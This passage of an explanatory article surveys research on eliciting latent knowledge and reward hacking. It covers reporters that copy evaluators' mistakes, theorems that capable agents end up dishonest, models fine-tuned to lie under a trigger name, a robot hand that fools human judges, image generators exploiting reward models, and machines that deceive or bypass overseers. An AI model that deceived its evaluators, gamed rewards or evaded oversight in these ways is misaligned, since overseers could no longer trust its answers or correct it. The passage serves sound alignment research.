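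The training answers also differ. An ordinary image dataset includes whatever answers the labellers chose, but Christiano and colleagues want to leave out every scene about which people are unsure. They consider data errors the easier part of the problem, and propose to penalise the reporter only for an answer that people consider clearly worse than an alternative, and to train another AI system to point out how people might be mistaken. Yudkowsky put more weight on label errors, and the clustered mistakes in image datasets suggest that these are hard to avoid when labellers work quickly.

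### When someone else supplies the answer

People could try to defeat the simulator by taking labels from someone who knows more than the observer. In the pedestal example, User1 may know that the object is wax and could label it in place of User2. In the ELK report's version, one person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person who watches the video, and the operator then provides the correct answer.

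Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives a wrong answer in training, which raises its loss. But a reporter could instead check the video and actions for all hundred weaknesses and match the operator's labels without using the predictor's knowledge of the theft. It would fail if the AI system exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows.

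This second reporter fails because it reasons for itself from the video and the actions, using human concepts, even though the predictor has already worked out the answer. It doesn't copy any particular person's mistakes. On this view, any reporter that does its own reasoning has the same problem, and simulating a particular observer is only one example. An image classifier is different because it has only the picture to reason from. The network trained on biopsy results drew its own conclusions from images of skin, as its makers wanted.

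Better-informed labellers can narrow the gap between the object and their judgment of it. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to speed up human science, so that people would understand more of what the predictor has learned. But they argue that training a network to predict something may take far less computation than explaining it to people. A network might predict how proteins fold long before anyone could explain why they fold that way. Even a person given the predictor's whole model might not find anything in it that corresponds to a diamond. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) named the mapping between the AI system's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty when it announced the report.

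### Two theorems about honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises part of this argument. It represents training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others, with special nodes for the agent's decision and its reward. An agent here is any system that has learned how to answer, so the results also cover systems that take no other actions.

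Let o be what the agent observes and Pr_A the probabilities in its own model of the world. An answer y to a question about the variable Y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ

An honest agent gives its own best guess, which can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, his decision is honest but false.

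The other central definition is of a robustly capable agent. An agent has a policy, or way of choosing answers, for each probability distribution over situations. It is robustly capable if each policy earns the highest possible expected reward under its distribution. Suppose an agent reports the weather from a set of instruments, and its reward depends on whether its reports match the actual weather. If the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, a robustly capable agent will ignore it and estimate the wind from the other instruments.

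The reward comes from an evaluator, whose answer is E. The agent gets 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some observations that occur in training,

argmax_y P(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | o)

This means that, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. The pictures with the faint line meet this condition because they are most likely labelled "strawberry" but most likely show wax fruit. Random slips in pressing the button don't meet it.

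Friedl and colleagues' first theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. The proof is short:

1. The agent earns the most by giving the evaluator's most likely answer, so a robustly capable agent gives that answer.
2. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt shows that, under certain conditions, an agent this capable must have an accurate model of its environment.
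3. The agent's own best guess is therefore the true value, and its answer differs from that guess.

Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator. The name describes only the agent's answers, so it applies even to a classifier that contains no model of a person. For a classifier, the first step restates the earlier result about the lowest loss, with a reward for matching the label instead of cross-entropy. The theorem adds that the agent's beliefs differ from its answers.

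The proof's third step cites a result that requires the agent's observations to determine the true value with certainty. The seamed strawberries don't quite meet this requirement, because 2% of them are real. The conclusion probably still holds, because an accurate enough model would still favour "none".

The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. The goals of giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer then have exactly the same best policies throughout training. If the training method does not favour one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator. In the paper's example, an AI system learns to judge whether code is correct. Even if a human engineer labelled every training example correctly, the system might have learned to predict the engineer's verdict, in which case it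 would approve code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

### Networks that fall short of the optimum

Neither theorem applies directly to an ordinary trained network, because no such network is optimal under every distribution. The first theorem's guarantee can also fail for an agent that is only slightly below the optimum. Suppose that 1% of the training pictures show the line and that the evaluator's answers match the labels. On the pictures with the line, an agent that honestly answers "none" matches the evaluator 20% of the time, compared with 80% for the simulator. Over the whole training set, honesty lowers the agent's average reward by 0.01 × 0.60, or 0.006, where the maximum is 1 per picture. An agent whose average reward is within 0.006 of the best possible could therefore be completely honest.

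Real networks often fall much further short than that. The network trained on dermatologists' labels repeated only about two-thirds of the majority's mistakes, so it was neither an honest agent nor a full simulator. Networks with limited features can filter out part of their supervisor's error, as some students trained on AlexNet's labels did. The theorem describes the limit as a system gets better at earning its reward. It suggests that more capable systems will copy more of the learnable mistakes, but it doesn't establish how quickly.

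The second theorem assumes that training is "indifferent" between two agents, which Friedl and colleagues define as meaning that it might produce either one, as far as the developers know. The theorem therefore shows little more than that developers who don't know which agent they will get can't be certain of getting the honest one. It gives no probability for either outcome. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee honesty. But training methods favour some solutions over others. For example, networks learn the common pattern before they memorise wrong labels. If someone could show that a method reliably favours the direct translator, the theorem would not apply to that method.

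Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This leaves out the mismatch in concepts that ARC considers the core difficulty, so the problem could be harder for real systems than the theorems suggest.

### Which reporter is simpler?

When two reporters fit the training answers equally well, the outcome depends on which one the training method tends to find. Neural networks seem to favour simple patterns, which is why much of the debate is about whether translating or simulating is simpler.

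Christiano and colleagues argue that the size of the simulator depends only on the human model, whereas the translator may have to grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the translator needs a complicated rule just to pick out a person. They are responding to the argument that translating is easier because the translator only needs to know how the predictor represents a few concepts, such as "diamond" and "room", while the simulator needs a complete model of how people reason.

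"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. In the example, people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of moving objects, while a predictor tracks every cell. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator only has to store how the objects behave, and the paper predicts that its length will grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is the shorter program.

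The true answer may still take few extra bits to specify if much of the translator can be left out and filled in later. A few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle. A search could then look for the one pattern in the predictor that fits these facts, and the result could be checked against everything else people know about diamonds. Christiano and colleagues consider this approach promising, but the search must be limited to a set of patterns that excludes the simulator, and they don't know whether that is possible.

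If the translator is shorter than the simulator, training could also choose it despite some mistakes in the training answers. Suppose training chose the reporter with the shortest total description, counting both the reporter and a list of the answers it gets wrong. With a million yes-or-no answers, listing one exception takes at most 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If the translator were 10,000 bits shorter than the simulator, training would still choose it with up to 500 systematic mistakes in the data, or 0.05%. If the translator were longer, training would choose the simulator even with perfect data. Training a neural network only loosely resembles a search for the shortest description, so these numbers illustrate the trade-off but don't predict an actual error rate.

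The simulator could be simpler than this comparison suggests. A predictor trained on videos of the world has probably learned a good deal about people, and a reporter might reuse that knowledge with little added complexity. Christiano and colleagues mention this possibility but set it aside. They argue that even if engineers prevented the reuse, the reporter could build its own model of a person, which could still be simpler than translating.

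Simplicity has very little effect on which label a network learns to give the wax strawberry. Once the network can detect the seam, connecting it with "none" is about as simple as connecting it with "strawberry", so the training labels determine which connection it learns. The simplest network ignores the seam. The argument about simplicity matters more for a reporter, which could work either by reading a large model of the world or by reconstructing a person's reasoning.

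### Penalties for the simulator

Another approach is to add a penalty, called a regulariser, that is larger for the simulator than for the translator. A penalty on complexity fails when the translator is the longer program, so Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising computation. The translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning for every question. This fails if a person's reasoning takes little computation to reproduce and the predictor is so large that looking anything up takes longer. They still find this more promising than penalising complexity, because a well-chosen set of difficult training scenes might give the translator a lasting advantage.

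A more elaborate idea is to look for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond, and the vault stops him 1% of the time. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. People think this is harmless and put the chance of camera tampering at 1%, but the predictor has learned that such plans corrupt the camera 49% of the time and make the diamond appear safe. The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of these cases.

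The human simulator explains each safe-looking video using a person's beliefs, under which a successful defence and tampering are equally likely. It reports each in about 25% of cases and almost never reports both, whereas unrelated events that common would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, with no link between them. People who compared many answers could notice the simulator's strange pattern without understanding how the tampering works. However, a reporter could learn to adjust its answers until they passed whatever checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such cheating is always possible, but they describe their argument as far from watertight.

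In early 2022 the centre offered prizes for further ideas. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, with 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Most submissions fell into a few families, each with a counterexample:

| Proposed rule | Why it might favour the translator | How a bad reporter could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The simulator gives the same answer whenever the videos are identical | It uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to vary its answers |
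| Penalise reporters that help to predict people's behaviour | The simulator contains a model of a person | It contains a scrambled model that is hard to reuse |
| Reward answers that help another AI system | True answers carry useful information | It hides a code in answers that people can't check |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | The simulator's answer flips once tampering becomes too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
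| Penalise the use of many activations | The translator may need only a few | A few activations may be enough to tell what a person will believe |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | Compression may discard what the reporter needs to predict a person's beliefs | The compression may itself work by simulating a person |

These counterexamples are weaker evidence against a method than a failed experiment would be. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, however unusual, because they want one that works no matter how the predictor turns out. Some of the counterexamples also need extra assumptions. One depends on compressing the predictor's state by simulating a person, which the Alignment Research Center notes may not be computationally feasible. A regulariser that fails in the worst case could still help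 with the networks that engineers actually train. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Language models with a wrong persona

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, tested linear probes as a simple kind of reporter. They fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic mistakes when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained the probes on the models' activations in the truthful context and applied them to prompts with Bob's name.

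The probes usually tracked the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong, especially in the middle layers. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUC between the untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than those used to train the probe. A separate detector of unusual internal activity flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUC of 0.95.

This internal test succeeded, since the activations tracked the truth while the answers followed a systematic mistake. But the models had learned to answer correctly when Bob's name was absent, so they had a direct use for the true answer that a classifier trained only on mistaken labels lacks. The vault's predictor does have a use for the truth, because it has to keep track of the theft to predict the video. The experiment's probes were also too simple to do much reasoning themselves, which may have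 kept them from simulating anyone. But a linear probe would probably not be enough if the predictor represented a diamond in a complicated way.

Researchers have since tried more flexible ways to read a model's activations. Friedl and colleagues cite activation oracles, a 2025 method that trains language models to explain activations. A more flexible reader can express more complicated translations, but it can also do more reasoning of its own. Friedl and colleagues call for more test models with hidden knowledge to try such methods on.

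### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach by changing what the model is told about its evaluator. Each training prompt includes a description of the evaluator, including any bias or weakness. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the model encountered in training. The method aims to have the model simulate an evaluator who makes fewer mistakes, rather than to stop it from simulating its evaluator.

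In the first experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on 6,300 politically slanted responses. Each training prompt named one of four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. At test time, the prompt described an unbiased evaluator instead. Another language model judged whether the answers to 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts were even-handed.

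The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was correct. When the answer was wrong, rejecting it always earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, which rose with s from 33% to 100% during training and was 0% at test time.

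Both experiments included a model trained without descriptions and one trained with shuffled descriptions that didn't match the feedback.

| Measure | No description | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed pairs | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Wrong sums accepted | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

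Correct descriptions helped in both experiments but shuffled ones did not, so the benefit didn't come from the extra text alone. In the political experiment, the method recovered just under half of the even-handedness that the slanted training had removed. The judge and the model that wrote the training responses were from the same family, which may have affected the scores.

The figures for wrong sums appear to be shares of all problems, about half of which had a wrong proposed answer. If so, the models trained without correct descriptions accepted nearly every wrong sum. The average for the new method combines six training runs that learned to follow the description with three that kept agreeing with the user.

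The arithmetic experiment is also easier than ELK. Accepting a wrong sum earned an average of 1, the same as rejecting it, so a model that didn't know the evaluator's suggestibility had no reason to prefer either answer. With correct descriptions, the right answer earned more whenever the stated suggestibility was below about 67%, and these cases made up half of the training range. The model was therefore often rewarded more for the truth, and it only had to continue that trend down to 0%. The slanted responses provided no such examples, but an article's even-handedness is not a hidden fact like the location of a diamond.

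In the vault example, no evaluator in training could detect the most sophisticated thefts. Engineers could describe an evaluator who is never fooled, but the model would have to work out that evaluator's answers without any examples of them. Harris and colleagues acknowledge a related worry, that a model may interpret a description in terms of the evaluators from its training and disregard a description that seems implausible. They expect models to take such descriptions seriously to some extent, but they are uncertain.

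## When a system tries to satisfy the classifier

A labeller's mistakes matter more when a machine can choose what the labeller sees. Most of the classifiers discussed so far classified pictures they were given. Engineers can also use a classifier to set a machine's goal, by rewarding the machine whenever it produces something the classifier identifies as a strawberry. The machine then searches for whatever earns the reward, including fakes that rarely occur in ordinary pictures.

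### What a search selects

Suppose a machine puts objects in front of a camera. Its score for each object is the classifier's confidence that the object is a strawberry, minus the object's cost. A real strawberry costs 0.50, and a wax one with a visible seam costs 0.10. In ordinary pictures, 99% of the strawberries are real and 1% are wax. Each of the classifiers below gives real strawberries a confidence of 0.99, so a real strawberry always scores 0.49.

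| Classifier | Confidence in wax | Net reward for real fruit | Net reward for wax | What the machine makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the object | 0.02 | 0.49 | −0.08 | Real strawberries |
| Predicts the labeller's judgment | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.70 | Wax |
| Overlooks the seam | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.89 | Wax |

These classifiers have almost the same average loss on ordinary pictures, but they lead to opposite results when used as goals. With either of the last two, the share of fakes rises from 1% to 100%. At these prices, wax is better value whenever the classifier's confidence in it exceeds 0.59, so this can happen even if the classifier doesn't favour wax over real fruit.

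A weaker search does less damage. If the machine draws n objects at random from the ordinary mix and keeps the one with the highest net reward, the chance that it keeps wax is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 1% for one object, 10% for ten, 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred.

This can happen even when fakes aren't easy to produce. Yudkowsky coined the name "Goodhart's curse" for the tendency of a search to find places where a measure overstates what people want. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten options whose estimated values are right on average. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates that are typically off by $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with estimates that are typically off by $100. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the option with the highest estimate is one of the bad ones about 90% of the time.

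According to the article, nobody has worked out exactly when the curse applies. If the measure and the true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the option that scores highest is still the best way to get a high true value. The danger is greatest when some options with very high scores are worth little, as with the wax.

### The robot hand

An early case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries different behaviours and training strengthens those that earn more reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of short video clips, a network learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward. About 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

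The same method failed when people used it to train a robot to pick things up. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the people judging the clips, so even a network that predicted their judgments perfectly would have rewarded it.

The engineers added thick white lines to the scene to give the labellers depth cues they had lacked, but somebody first had to notice the problem. The case is a single anecdote with a video, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

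### Image generators tuned on human preference

Image generators, which make pictures from written prompts, provide better measurements. Engineers often tune them with a reward model, a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer. Asking people throughout training would be impractical, as *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) explains. A common type of reward model gives each picture a score r and assumes that

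P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Tuning changes the generator so that its pictures score higher. According to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), reward hacking occurs when the scores rise but people judge the pictures to be worse.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare pictures without knowing which generator made them. They tuned two generators against this model and, separately, against PickScore, a public reward model. Two language models then judged how often the tuned generator's picture was better than the original's.

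| Generator | Reward model | Tuned version preferred by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Tuned version preferred by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram-4 | Arena | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram-4 | PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

A figure of 50% would mean no improvement. Each figure is for the best of five versions saved during tuning. Ideogram-4 also received a reward for legible text, because tuning had damaged its lettering. For FLUX.2-dev, Ban and colleagues report that the reward kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then fell.

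When FLUX.2-dev was tuned on preference alone, it added generic decoration and left out things the prompt had requested. Adding rewards for following the prompt helped, but an audit of 205 failures still found two recurring exploits. The generator wrote unrequested garbled text, such as on a napkin, and drifted towards photorealism when the prompt called for another style, such as a storybook illustration.

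Ban's team then built detectors for both exploits. If a detector found one, it cancelled any positive preference reward for that picture. With the Arena reward model, this version beat the original in 63.5% of Gemini's comparisons. When the generator instead earned extra reward for passing the detectors, the figure was 52.6%. Ban and colleagues prefer cancelling the reward because a reward for passing gives the generator something new to exploit.

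People also preferred the final version of FLUX.2-dev, which averaged the weights of networks tuned with and without the detectors. Its rating on Arena's public leaderboard rose by 69 points, which on the usual scale means winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. People did not vote on the versions tuned on preference alone, so the evidence that these versions got worse comes mainly from language models.

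*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) examines why reward models miss such flaws. The researchers' tuned generators produced oversaturated colours, bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had marked one as flawed in this way and the other as sound. HPS, a widely used model of human preference, scored the sound picture higher in only 108 pairs, little better than chance.

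Tuning on HPS made pictures less realistic in a larger generator but more realistic in a smaller one. With GPT-4o as the judge, realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475 in the version with 7 billion weights, while the score for beauty rose from 0.553 to 0.653. In the version with 1 billion weights, realism rose from 0.355 to 0.452. The smaller generator started much lower, so it may have had more to gain from pictures that merely looked better.

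These generators mostly exploited a different weakness from the one the robot exploited. People can see an extra limb, so when a picture with one still scores well, the reward model's score doesn't match the judgment of the people it learned from. The robot exploited a difference between people's judgment and the object itself, so only its case clearly shows a search finding the labellers' errors. Vivid colour may be another such case if voters who compare pictures quickly really do favour it.

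### Staying close to approved examples

Yudkowsky suggests, as one possible remedy, making the machine stay close to examples that people have approved. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of a concept that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. The simplest rule is "odd numbers", which also admits −1 and enormous odd numbers. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" also fits the examples and admits far fewer other numbers. A list of the four approved numbers would be even narrower, but the machine couldn't produce anything new.

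The article's practical example is a machine that makes burritos. A machine shown a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin as a bad example may still make one poisoned with ricin. A narrow rule based on safe burritos could exclude both, even if nobody had thought of ricin. The rule has to cover the burritos themselves, because a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical in a picture. The machine should also prefer familiar methods, such as buying ingredients from a shop, and report any unusual step to its user.

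Yudkowsky objects that a powerful search could exploit flaws in the definition of "close". Even a narrow concept may include a few dangerous cases, and the search may favour those. A machine could also stay close to the approved examples and still make wax strawberries if people had approved some by mistake.

A commenter on Arbital doubts that narrow concepts need separate work. If people have a procedure that can determine, given enough time, whether something is a burrito, then a machine that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would earn a high reward by making only clear examples. This argument depends on the procedure being right. If a similar procedure for strawberries accepts wax ones, some of the "definite" strawberries will be wax.

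Engineers already use a related method for image generators, a penalty for moving away from the original generator. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the best solution under such a penalty:

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(R(x)/β)

Here p₀(x) is the original probability of making picture x, R(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In the strawberry example, if the classifier predicts the labeller's judgment, real fruit gets a reward of 0.49 and wax gets 0.70. Starting from 1% wax, the machine would make 1.2% wax with β = 1, 7.6% with β = 0.1, 40% with β = 0.05 and almost only wax with β = 0.02. A strong penalty keeps fakes rare but also limits useful changes.

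He et al. found the same trade-off when they rewarded a generator for legible text. The other columns show the generator's scores on HPSv3, a preference model not used in the tuning, and on a measure of how varied its pictures were.

| Tuning, after 600 steps | Legible text | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
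| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

GARDO applies the penalty to only about 10% of the pictures, those whose reward looks suspiciously high compared with scores from two other models. It also updates the generator used for comparison and gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the rest. GARDO largely avoided the trade-off in this experiment, but the two other models can also be wrong. On Hong and colleagues' pairs, counting ties as half, one of them favoured the sound picture 42% of the time and the other 68%. A flaw that all the models miss would go unpenalised. *Goodhart's Curse* makes a similar objection to machines that avoid cases they are unsure about, because a search can find cases where they are confidently wrong.

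### Asking which concept was meant

Another remedy is for the machine to detect when its examples fit several concepts and ask people which one they meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* uses an old fable about a network trained to find tanks in photographs. All the photographs with tanks happened to be taken on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise bright pictures.

Asking about borderline cases would not have revealed the mistake. A network that relies on brightness would show people meaningless pictures of medium brightness, and people would answer "no tank". The network would learn only that tanks require very bright pictures. To reveal the mistake, the machine has to find a different concept that also fits the examples. Arbital suggests retraining the machine with the learned concept blocked, or checking whether new examples generated from that concept can be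 told apart from the approved ones.

Yudkowsky mainly objects to how the machine tests the alternatives. If it tests them on the pedestal, the answer to every experiment comes from User2's button.

| Experiment | Is it a strawberry? | Does User2 think so? | Is the button pressed? | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing plastic strawberry | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty pedestal, and a small robot presses the button | No | No | Yes | Yes |

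The plastic strawberry is evidence against the hypothesis "strawberry", and the robot is evidence against "what User2 thinks is a strawberry". "Whatever gets the button pressed" fits both cases and will fit any other, because the recorded answer is the button press. More experiments can therefore only strengthen the wrong conclusion. Adding a User3 who can overrule the button doesn't solve this, because the machine could learn to deceive or bypass User3 too.

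The machine could instead describe a hypothetical case to User2 and ask about it before acting. If it tells her that the fruit is plastic, she can say that isn't what she meant. The machine must describe the case honestly and in terms she understands, and work on eliciting latent knowledge is meant to solve both problems.

### Tying the concept to an earlier cause

Yudkowsky also considers restricting which link in the causal chain the concept may refer to. The machine would look for a simple relation between strawberries and button presses that bypasses its model of User2's mind or hand. Engineers might require it to keep everything it learns about User2 in a separate part of its model, or stop the strawberry concept from growing more complex once it works well.

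Yudkowsky objects that the forbidden concept could return in another form, because the best predictor of the button still depends on User2. The machine's description of the fruit could grow more detailed until it described whatever fools her, without mentioning her. The problem might also appear only after training, if the machine did not understand User2 until then. He still thinks the approach might work.

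An ordinary image classifier has no separate parts for the fruit and the labeller, so engineers can't apply this restriction to it directly. They can instead take the label from an earlier cause themselves, as with a biopsy. But a machine rewarded for the laboratory's result would still have a reason to interfere with the sample.

Yudkowsky proposed a toy test of whether a machine can learn such a goal. The machine would need a causal model of its surroundings and would have to be able to learn concepts about any part of that model, including its own sensor readings. It would have to pursue a learned concept while able to fool its sensors or make fake objects. It would pass if it pursued the real object even when a fake was available. A harder version would add a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes and, after training, give the machine new ways to fool her or press the button.

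It is unclear whether anyone has built the full test. The robot hand and the image generators meet only part of it. They could, and sometimes did, produce results that only looked good to a person or a reward model, but nothing in their training could make the goal depend on the object rather than on the judgment of it.
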